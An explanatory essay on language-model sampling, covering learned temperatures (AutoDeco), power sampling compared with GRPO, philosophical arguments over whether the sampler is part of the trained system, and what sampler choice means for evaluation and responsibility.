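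The heads learn from correct solutions to math problems, written by the models in the experiment. At each token, training adjusts the heads to make the solution's next token more likely. To do this, the software needs to know how a small change in top-p would change that token's probability. Ordinary top-p can't provide this, because a small change in p usually has no effect and occasionally makes a token appear or vanish. AutoDeco therefore replaces the cutoff during training with a gradual one. It sorts the tokens by probability, calculates the running total c_i up to and including token i, and multiplies each probability by

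$$m_i = \exp\big(-\alpha \max(0,\ c_i - \hat P)\big)$$

before rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here P̂ is the predicted top-p and α, set to 30, controls how steeply the weights fall.

In the three-token example at T = 1, the running totals are 0.67, 0.91 and 1. With P̂ = 0.9, A keeps its full weight, B keeps 74 per cent and C keeps 5 per cent. The final probabilities are 0.78, 0.21 and 0.005, compared with 0.73, 0.27 and 0 under ordinary top-p. Raising P̂ slightly now raises the probabilities of B and C slightly, so the head can learn.

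The gradual cutoff only approximates ordinary top-p. If token A has 99 per cent of the probability and token B has 1 per cent, ordinary top-p at 0.9 removes B. The gradual version cuts A's weight nearly as much as B's, so B keeps about 0.7 per cent. AutoDeco uses the gradual version only in training, so it has its own small mismatch between training and serving.

Wang and colleagues present AutoDeco as a way to make language models "end-to-end", with training optimising the sampler as well as the model. In their experiments, however, they froze the models and trained only the heads, for 400 steps. They left training the two together for future work.

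The learned temperatures also depend on how the head is trained. If the solutions were unfiltered samples from the model itself, the head's best prediction would be the temperature that produced them. Any other result has to come from discarding wrong solutions or adjusting the loss. One adjustment skips a large share, for example 60 per cent, of the tokens where the solution agrees with the model's top choice, because those tokens push the temperature towards zero. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at T = 1, skipping 60 per cent of the cases where the first one appears leaves a ratio of 36 to 10, which the model would match best at a temperature of about 1.7. A second adjustment pushes the temperature down by giving less weight to tokens to which the model gave very low probabilities.

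The table shows average accuracy on four math benchmarks, with 128 answers per problem for the two sampled methods.

| Model | Greedy | T = 1, no truncation | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 56.6 | 58.1 |

On four benchmarks outside math, AutoDeco beat sampling at T = 1 by 0.8 to 3.4 points on average. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the paper reports a gain of 4.4 points on these tasks, but the gain calculated from the four scores it lists is only about 1.6.

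A careful operator wouldn't use either baseline in the table, and the paper doesn't report a score for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at DeepSeek's recommended setting. Wang and colleagues also made a harder comparison, with the best fixed values they could find by searching on the test questions. AutoDeco scored within a point of those values on every model and benchmark. That is impressive for a method that never saw the test questions, but it also suggests that varying the settings from token to token adds little to well-chosen fixed values. The main gain is that nobody has to find those values, which differ between tasks. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the best were 0.8 and 0.9 on one math contest but 0.3 and 0.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

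AutoDeco's temperature and top-p heads each raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME score by roughly 3 to 3.5 points when used alone, nearly as much as both together. *TempQuant* (2026), which learns both settings for models compressed to low precision, found temperature much more important. Learning one top-p for the whole model gave an average accuracy of 28.3 per cent, and learning temperature as well raised it to 40.0 per cent. No one appears to have independently replicated AutoDeco.

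### Who controls a learned temperature

AutoDeco gives some support to Anthropic's and Google's advice that operators should use written instructions in place of temperature. Wang and colleagues noticed that asking for more certain answers sometimes lowered the predicted temperature, and then trained the heads to respond reliably to such requests. Asking for low diversity lowered the average predicted temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and it fell for 99 of 100 questions. But asking for no randomness produced only a modest drop, so an operator who needs near-greedy output couldn't get it this way. The released models don't include this feature.

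A learned temperature can work alongside the operator's own. *TempQuant* accepts a requested temperature and adjusts the compressed model's settings to suit it. With downloaded weights, an operator could also multiply each of AutoDeco's predicted temperatures by 0.8.

Later systems differ in how closely they tie the sampler to the weights. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an adapter on top of a frozen model. The adapter chooses the settings for each token based on the model's internal state and the number of tokens left in the budget, which a fixed temperature can't take into account. Training was unstable until the researchers, among other changes, excluded tokens that the model was already more than 95 per cent sure of. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* makes the sampler part of the trained system by training the temperature and token policies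 on the same reward.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, by contrast, learns a temperature policy for training and discards it before serving. On math benchmarks with 1.5-billion-parameter models, this method still beat the best fixed training temperature by 1.9 per cent on average.

### Sampling whole texts

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the weights alone and changed what the sampler aims for. If p(x) is the probability that a base model writes the complete text x, they try to draw texts from the power distribution

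$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from the similar method of sampling at a temperature of 1/α, which raises each token's probability to the power α separately, without accounting for what could follow. Suppose a model can write only four two-token texts: ab with probability 0.40, and ba, bb and bc with probability 0.20 each.

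| Text | T = 1 | T = 0.5, token by token | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| ba, bb or bc (each) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

A model might produce one of four texts, where "ab" has probability 0.4 and three texts starting with "b" have probability 0.2 each. The first token is then "a" with probability 0.4 and "b" with probability 0.6. At T = 0.5, the sampler squares these token probabilities to get weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so it picks "b" more often than before, and "ab", the most likely text, becomes less likely. The power distribution instead squares the probabilities of whole texts, which gives weights of 0.16 for "ab" and 0.04 for each of the other three, so "ab" becomes more likely. In a solution to a math problem, "a" could be a step that leads to one high-probability argument, and "b" a step that leads to many half-convincing continuations.

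No one can compute the sum over all texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens at T = 0.25. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version x′ or the old version x. It accepts x′ with probability

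$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. After ten such attempts, it adds the next block and repeats the process. No checker takes part, and the only guide is how likely the model finds the text.

For answers of 679 tokens, the average in Karan and Du's math tests, this method requires about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiplier grows with length, so a 20,000-token chain of reasoning would need about 260 times as many with the same block size. They estimate that sampling this way takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size, but a developer would have to repeat the extra sampling for every answer after training only once.

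### Power sampling against GRPO

They compared power sampling with versions of the same models trained by GRPO on math problems. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and HumanEval has 164 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of each set solved with one answer per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
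| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling recovered 87 per cent of GRPO's gain without changing any weights. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 recovered 67 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't require power sampling. On GPQA, power sampling trailed GRPO by 1.0 and 3.6 points on the Qwen models and led by 0.5 on Phi-3.5-mini.

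The Phi-3.5-mini results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. GRPO barely improved that model on math and made it worse at programming, so power sampling beat a training run that had failed. Power sampling's lead in programming on the Qwen models is more meaningful, but GRPO had trained those models only on math.

Theory gives a reason to expect partial success. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, its ideal result multiplies each text's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the checker's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that replacing R with β(α − 1) log p(x) gives exactly the power distribution. Power sampling therefore does what reinforcement learning would do if the reward were the model's own confidence,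 so it helps only where likely texts tend to be right. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) derives a sampler that uses both signals, combining a temperature with an extra preference for continuations that a verifier would accept.

### Does it sample what it claims to sample?

Talwar and colleagues argue that practical power samplers never get close to the power distribution. They found that with a large α, Karan and Du's algorithm accepts almost any rewrite that makes the text more likely, and then gets stuck. *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster successor, extends many partial texts in parallel and matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 tests. But when Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial texts, the effective number of different samples fell to about eight within 64 tokens.

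They then tried a much cruder method that writes 16 texts at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most likely. On MATH500 it scored 70.0 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for sampling at a temperature of 0.25. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also found no consistent difference in accuracy between using power samplers and keeping the most likely of several answers.

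Getting closer to the power distribution doesn't reliably help. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it directly, using a method called Power-RLOO. It samples and scores text at T = 1/α throughout, so the trained part only has to learn what low temperature misses. Power-RLOO beat the other methods on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, with 78.4 per cent on MATH500, but fell behind Power-SMC on Phi-3.5-mini. On the base version of Qwen, it collapsed into very short answers.

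The collapse follows from the definition, because every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, fifty extra tokens make a text about 200 times less likely, and with α = 4 they make it more than a billion times less likely. A perfect power sampler could produce no long reasoning at all, and practical samplers still produce it only because they are imperfect.

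This criticism removes the explanation for Karan and Du's results, but most of the results still stand. Copying the most likely partial texts is also a sampling method that raises accuracy without training. However, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that the gains can disappear when an operator combines several answers. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 55 per cent of the time, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over many samples gets both right. If sharpening changes the rates to 95 and 35 per cent, average accuracy rises from 55 to 65 per cent, but the vote now gets the second question wrong.

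### Harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling independently and against a stronger baseline, ordinary sampling at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95. On MATH500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models, and versions trained with GRPO scored about 10 points above that. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and the trained models led by 6 to 14 points. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the trained models led in every comparison.

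Power sampling also made long answers less reliable. On AIME, 22.4 per cent of responses had no final answer, compared with 12.2 per cent under ordinary sampling, and 13.1 per cent ended in repetition, compared with 6.7 per cent. Karan and Du had reported that their method solved more problems than GRPO when given several attempts. With eight attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues found no benefit over ordinary sampling for Qwen3-4B-Base, which solved 408 of the MATH500 problems at least once with ordinary sampling and 400 with power sampling.

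They also found that much of what training had added lay in the tokens where the two models' top choices differed, about 4 per cent of the total. When they let the base model write an answer but substituted the trained model's top token at those points, accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. No temperature could have made those substitutions, because temperature never changes which token ranks first. Power sampling can change the ranking, but it scores each option only by continuations that are already likely under the base model.

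Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. That increase was about a third of the gain from training, and an operator can get it with downloaded weights and no additional training.

### What this means for hosted models

All these experiments used open-weight models, and the power-sampling tests used small ones that mostly wrote short answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published their full samplers, so any of them might use learned temperatures, a more elaborate search or plain sampling at T = 1. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which, because they can estimate next-token probabilities by repeating a request many times but can't separate them into logits and a temperature. Likewise, no test of outputs can reveal a fixed temperature that a developer has built into the last layer.

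Operators can't easily run power sampling on these services either. It needs the probability of every generated token and the ability to restart the model in the middle of a text. OpenAI doesn't return log-probabilities when GPT-5.2 reasons, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects requests that supply the beginning of its answer.

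## Arguments over whether the sampler is part of the trained system

Outsiders can't tell whether a hosted model's temperature is built into its last layer or set in the serving software. There may not even be a fact about where the trained model stops and its sampler starts. Few philosophers have written about samplers, so most of the arguments have to be adapted from other debates, such as the long-running ones over the boundaries of minds and agents.

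### Four views

On the policy view, the developer trained a policy that includes the sampler. Reinforcement learning rewards texts that the weights and a sampler produce together. An operator who lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changes the probability of almost every text the model could write, and so runs a different policy. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) lends this view some indirect support. It compares language models with the human agents whose beliefs, desires and intentions produced the training text, and describes an agent's latent state as arising during sampling. If that is right, the weights don't fully account for the agent.

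On the weights view, the developer trained the weights, and the sampler is a condition under which people use them. Derek Shiller makes the best case for this in an article for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Training the weights costs a great deal, whereas a sampler is a short script that someone can replace halfway through a text without changing the weights. The script could pick the third most likely token every time, or let a focus group choose among the top candidates, and it would be odd to call the focus group part of the model. Shiller concludes that the sampler "utilizes but doesn't constitute" whatever mind there may be.

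He is writing about minds and their welfare rather than training. He concedes in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback samples outputs, but he still regards the result as predicting scripts. That reply is weaker for reasoning models, because a checker rewards them for right answers, whether or not those answers resemble any existing text.

In one thought experiment, Shiller imagines a model trained to give 99 per cent of the probability at every step to the words "foo" and "bar", and to spread the last 1 per cent over sensible continuations. With a sampler that discards "foo" and "bar", the model produces nearly normal text. Shiller sees no reason to deny this model the kinds of cognition a normal one has, since most of its computation would go into sorting the sensible words. A defender of the policy view would answer that the same weights produce gibberish with an ordinary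 sampler, so the competence belongs to the weights and the sampler together.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) takes a position between these two views. It examines whether experimenters can measure a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "no" 30 per cent at T = 1. The count will suggest a confidence of 94 per cent at T = 0.3, 80 per cent at 0.6 and 64 per cent at 1.5, and with top-p at 0.6 the answer will always be "yes". The paper places any real confidence in the weights and treats the user's temperature as a factor outside the model that distorts the measurement. But it allows that the temperature used in training, typically 1 with no truncation, may not be arbitrary, and so may reflect the weights more accurately than other settings.

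On the service view, the system is everything the developer serves, including the sampler, the standing instructions, the tools and the filters. Chalmers draws a similarly wide boundary in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that people who chat with a model are talking to a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, which is neither the abstract model nor the hardware. One of his criteria for such an interlocutor, as listed in Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), is interactivity, which means that it must actually process the inputs and produce the outputs that it seems to. Weights without a sampler produce no reply, so this criterion seems to require that the interlocutor include a sampler, whatever its temperature.

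*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) supports the service view in another way. It argues that we can use the word "belief" with less caution as developers add capabilities, such as a camera and a robot's arms, to a system built on a language model. If how we can describe a system depends on everything attached to it, the weights are too small a unit to consider alone. But the same reasoning would count much more than the sampler as part of the system.

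On the last view, whether the sampler is part of the system depends on what someone wants to know. Comparing the weights is enough to tell whether two downloaded files contain the same model, but explaining why an answer looped also requires the temperature. Beckmann and Butlin accept something similar about minds, where the criteria vary so much that perhaps no single answer will be clearly correct. Even so, an answer about the sampler can be wrong once the question is fixed. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on mechanical matters and leaves out phenomenology, meaning what experience is like, if there is any. The sampler's status is also a mechanical matter, and settling it wouldn't show that a model experiences anything.

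### If a layer can do the sampler's work

The argument from absorption holds that the temperature should count as part of the model. Rescaling a model's last layer can have exactly the same effect as setting a temperature. Since the last layer is part of the model, it seems arbitrary to count the rescaling as part of it but not the temperature.

The premise about arrangements that do the same job resembles the best-known principle in this area, which Clark and Chalmers proposed in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They argued that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as thinking when done inside the head. Their example is the computer game Tetris, whose players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select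 the button. They then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers ask what justifies treating the button differently. For temperature, the rescaled layer corresponds to the implant and the sampler setting to the button.

The obvious objection is that the parity argument can be reversed. According to *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends*, an internalist can adopt a rival parity principle, and choosing between the two principles requires deciding beforehand whether the mind extends. A defender of the weights view can similarly argue that if a temperature of 0.6 isn't part of the model when it sits in the serving software, it is still only a sampler setting when someone stores it in the last layer. The equivalence of the two arrangements doesn't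 establish whether the temperature is part of the model in both cases or in neither.

A more serious problem with using absorption to support the policy view is that a developer can absorb any temperature above zero into the model by rescaling, including one never used in training. The argument therefore gives no more reason to count the training temperature as part of the model than 0.3 or 5. It also doesn't apply to truncation or greedy decoding, which rescaling can't reproduce.

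Absorbing the temperature into the weights undermines one version of the weights view, which holds that the weights really contain the probabilities at T = 1. Rescaling changes those probabilities even though the model has learned nothing new. A more careful defender can say that the weights contain the ranking of the tokens and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores, which rescaling preserves, and that the overall scale is a convention. This position is coherent, but it implies that the weights alone don't determine how random the model is.

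### What training selected

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a thing's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why it exists now. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function even of a heart too damaged to do it. Applied to reinforcement learning, her theory provides an argument for the policy view. Training kept the changes to the weights that made successful texts more likely, and a particular sampler drew those texts. The function of the weights is therefore to produce good texts with that sampler, and a description of the trained system without the sampler omits part of what was selected.

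The final step doesn't follow, even on Millikan's theory. She distinguishes an item that has a function from the "Normal conditions" under which its ancestors performed that function. Eyes evolved in light and are useless without it, but light isn't part of an eye. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each update changes the weights but not the sampler, so the sampler looks like one of these conditions.

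A defender of the policy view can reply that light comes to the eye from outside, whereas everything the network writes passes through the sampler. Clark and Chalmers also argue that a brain can develop around a reliable external structure, such as language, until the structure is no longer an add-on. They compare this with a fish that swims efficiently by using swirls in the water, some of which it makes with its tail. Weights may adapt to a sampler in a similar way, for example by producing wider gaps between logits to offset a high training temperature.

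This reply shows that a sampler can affect the weights. That alone does not establish that the sampler is part of the trained system, just as a lock is not part of the key cut to fit it. The two theories are also hard to combine, because Millikan's relies wholly on the past, while Clark and Chalmers rely mainly on present features.

Even if selection could make a sampler part of the system, it would be hard to say which sampler. DeepSeek used two temperatures to train R1 and a third to evaluate it. If a company keeps the checkpoint that scores best at the test temperature, that temperature also helps explain why the model has those weights. Earlier, the model learned to predict existing text with no sampler, using probabilities computed at T = 1. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* treats T = 1 as non-arbitrary because of this stage, in which the probabilities are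 estimates of the next token that training corrects when they are wrong. Reinforcement learning then changes those probabilities to earn rewards. The privileged temperature for interpreting a reasoning model's predictions may therefore differ from the one for judging its success.

Developers may repeat a temperature of 0.6 from one model card to the next because it worked before. On Millikan's theory, that history would give the setting its own function and make it a separate item that works together with the weights. The argument from selection is most convincing for systems such as the one in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, where training adjusts both the temperature and the weights on the same reward, so training shapes the sampler as well as depending on it.

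### Fuel and gearboxes

Many reasoning models loop under greedy decoding, and some write nonsense at a temperature of 1.5 with top-p. Such models need a sampler with the right settings, but defenders of the weights view argue that this doesn't make the sampler part of the model. They compare the sampler to the fuel in a diesel engine. The engine's designers chose every dimension with diesel in mind and tested it with no other fuel, and petrol may ruin it, but nobody lists diesel among the engine's components.

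The best reply in defense of the policy view is that a sampler is more like a gearbox than like fuel. An engine consumes fuel, whereas a sampler turns the network's output into something usable at every step, as a gearbox does for an engine. A gearbox is part of the car, and third gear is a state the gearbox can be in. On this comparison, the sampler is part of any system that writes text, and the temperature is a setting of the sampler. People who argue about samplers often confuse the part with its setting. Manual and automatic cars both have gearboxes, though the driver chooses the gear in a manual and mostly doesn't in an automatic. It is therefore consistent to think that the sampler is part of the system and that the operator should set the temperature.

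A defender of the weights view can argue that weights are useful even without a sampler, since they can be used to score an existing text or calculate how likely a given answer is. Beckmann and Butlin describe a common case in which a conversation moves to another server. The new server usually processes the transcript again from the start, a step called pre-filling. It reads the model's earlier tokens from the transcript instead of sampling them and rebuilds essentially the same internal states, so the network can have those states without a sampler.

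That is good evidence about the states but weaker evidence about the trained system, because a sampler first had to generate the transcript, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for generating text. A more serious problem for the policy view is that models can work well across a wide range of sampling settings. With a suitable truncation rule, Roush and colleagues' coding agents did as well at T = 1.5 as at T = 1. If very different samplers work equally well, a model needs some sampler from a wide family, and the one used in training has no special status.

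### Who can change the setting

Rejecting other temperatures, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 4.7, doesn't make the sampler part of the model, because a check in the software that receives requests can't alter what the developer trained. The most natural argument for the service view is that a product's parts are the things its maker fixes and its users can't change. That argument is bad as it stands, because it would make the sampler part of Kimi K2.5 on Moonshot's own service but not on an operator's machine, and part of GPT-5.2 only while reasoning is switched on.

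The sampler can be compared to a phone battery, which is part of the phone whether the owner can swap it or it is sealed in. Sealing the battery in changes only who can replace it.

A better version of the argument holds that access matters because it affects reliability. Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. They argue that the notebook holds some of his beliefs because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily and trusts what he finds in it. A book he looked at once wouldn't qualify. A sampler fixed by the developer is more like Otto's notebook than one that operators change with every request, because it is always there in the same form.

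But reliability can't show that only the developer's sampler is part of the system. An operator who runs downloaded weights at temperature 0.8 for a year has coupled them to that sampler as reliably as a hosted service could. Clark and Chalmers also imagine plug-in modules for the brain, such as extra short-term memory, and hold that a module is part of the person's thinking while it is plugged in. By that standard, whatever sampler is running is part of the running system. The service view fits this result only if it is widened to cover whatever anyone serves, including operators other than the developer.

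Reinforcement learning has a convention for separating an agent from its environment that doesn't depend on developers or operators. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent under this rule. A language model's network outputs logits but doesn't control the temperature, so the sampler would fall outside too. In a system such as AutoDeco, where the network outputs the temperature, the sampler would be part of the agent.

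Yet Sutton and Barto's textbook also defines a policy by the probabilities of actions. If the actions are tokens, their probabilities depend on the temperature, so the temperature is part of the policy. The mathematics also allows the whole list of logits to be treated as the action, with the environment sampling a token from it. Every set of weights has the same expected score under both descriptions, so the same weights are best. The policy view's main argument, that reinforcement learning trains a policy that includes the sampler, is true when tokens are the actions. That is the usual description, but the mathematics doesn't require it, and Sutton and Barto allow the boundary between agent and environment to be drawn in different places for different purposes.

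Another test of what is internal to a model is whether the model can report it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call temperature an internal property of the process that generates tokens. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents and answered "high". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. They give examples but do not measure a success rate.

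*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that a model with real access to its own state should describe that state more accurately than an outsider who sees only the text. Its experiment used sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above, and compared each model's report on itself with guesses by other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the sentence and were no more accurate than the other models' guesses.

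This finding is expected, since the temperature can affect the network's later computation only through the text. It supports the claim that temperature is outside the network, which few people would dispute. It doesn't show that temperature is outside the system, since people have no inner access to most of what happens in their own brains. Comșa and Shanahan use "internal" for processes hidden from the user, and they admit that the distinction isn't sharp. By that definition, temperature is internal for a chat user and external for the operator who set it, so the word is a poor guide to what the developer trained.

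### One set of weights, several samplers

Qwen recommends different sampler settings for different uses of Qwen3.6. If the sampler is part of the trained system, Qwen seems to have released several systems in one file. Most people would call Qwen3.6 one model, which counts in favour of the view that the trained system is just the weights.

A defender of the policy view could answer that a single policy can use different temperatures for different tasks, as *Let it Calm* does for different points in a solution. That would work if Qwen had trained the model with a rule linking task to temperature, but Qwen hasn't published one. Without such a rule, the defender has to accept that there are several policies. This may still be compatible with the policy view, judging by how philosophers already count minds.

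Beckmann and Butlin describe a debate in which one set of weights routinely supports many individuals. On the simulator view, which they trace to the writer Janus and to Shanahan and colleagues, a model trained only to predict text can produce a vast range of characters, from a physician to a Shakespearean villain. The weights then resemble the laws of a small world, and sampling runs the world forward one token at a time. This comparison doesn't settle whether the sampler is part of the trained system. The temperature helps determine how the world unfolds, so it looks like one of the laws, but it doesn't belong to any of the characters.

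Changing the temperature mid-conversation is a sharper test of identity. Beckmann and Butlin argue that switching to a different model replaces one mind, or something like a mind, with another. A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate streams of this information, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the information resembles an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the line and shaped the words that followed. A new model can't use the old model's stored results, so it has to build its own from the transcript and may settle on a different rhyme.

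Changing the temperature leaves all those stored results in place and usable. By Beckmann and Butlin's standard, then, the same individual continues, even if the higher temperature makes the sampler pick a word that spoils the rhyme. This is the best argument for leaving the sampler out of a model's identity, but it depends on their claim that the stored results connect one step to the next in the right way. They report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch sees little connection between steps beyond the transcript and the similarity of the weights. If he is right, the sampler matters more, because it chooses every word the model adds to the transcript.

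### What a test result is about

For evaluation, whether the sampler is part of the trained system matters less than what the evaluator wants to claim. A benchmark score measures the weights run with a particular sampler, prompt and token limit. On AIME 2025, the starting model for AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 scored 3 points lower at one temperature than at another. A rival whose score fell between those two would beat it at one temperature and lose to it at the other, so evaluators can't say which model is better at mathematics until they fix the samplers.

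Testing each model at its developer's recommended setting is fair if the aim is to compare products as their developers intend them to be used. Testing all of them at T = 0.6 is less neutral than it looks, because the effect of that temperature depends on the scale of each model's logits. An evaluator who wants to know what the weights can do should try several settings, because a model may solve some problems only at certain temperatures.

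The difference is greatest for rare and dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model behaves harmfully only if it picks the less likely of two tokens at one point, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent at T = 1, and an evaluator runs the test 1,000 times.

| Sampler | Chance of harm in one run | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 | 0.001% | 1% |
| T = 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| T = 1.5 | 1% | Nearly 100% |
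| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer hosts the model and fixes the sampler at T = 1 with top-p 0.95, a safety test that finds no problems at that setting is relevant to its users. The same result gives almost no reassurance about downloaded weights, because anyone can switch off top-p. A safety report on an open-weight model should therefore cover samplers that the developer would never recommend. A report on a hosted service can concentrate on the settings the service allows, but the tests need repeating if the provider changes them.

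### Who answers for a failure

Responsibility for a harmful output depends less on whether the sampler is part of the trained system than on who chose the setting, what warning they had and who could have prevented the harm. On the policy view, a developer may be right that an operator who raised the temperature to 1.5 was running a system nobody had trained, but this doesn't excuse a company that released the weights knowing that people could do it. The weights view could lead people to blame the developer whatever the setting, because its weights were always involved, but that would be unfair if the sampler always picked the third most likely token.

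Fixing the sampler therefore adds to a developer's responsibility. If Claude Opus 4.7 loops at the only temperature Anthropic allows, no operator's choice of temperature can explain it. With open weights, an operator who ignores a specific warning against greedy decoding should be held responsible for the resulting loops. The case for blaming the operator is weaker if the model card recommends 0.6 without a reason and the operator picks 0.8, because a recommendation isn't a warning and most tests have found little harm from a change of that size. A provider that accepts every temperature from 0 to 2 without comment should share the blame for incoherent text at 2.

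Often the user who encounters the failure never chose a sampling setting, because a program such as Aider or llama.cpp applied its own default. The makers of that program are then better placed than the model's developer or the user to prevent the problem, and they should at least disclose the values it sends. Otherwise, someone investigating the failure may start from a log that shows the wrong setting.
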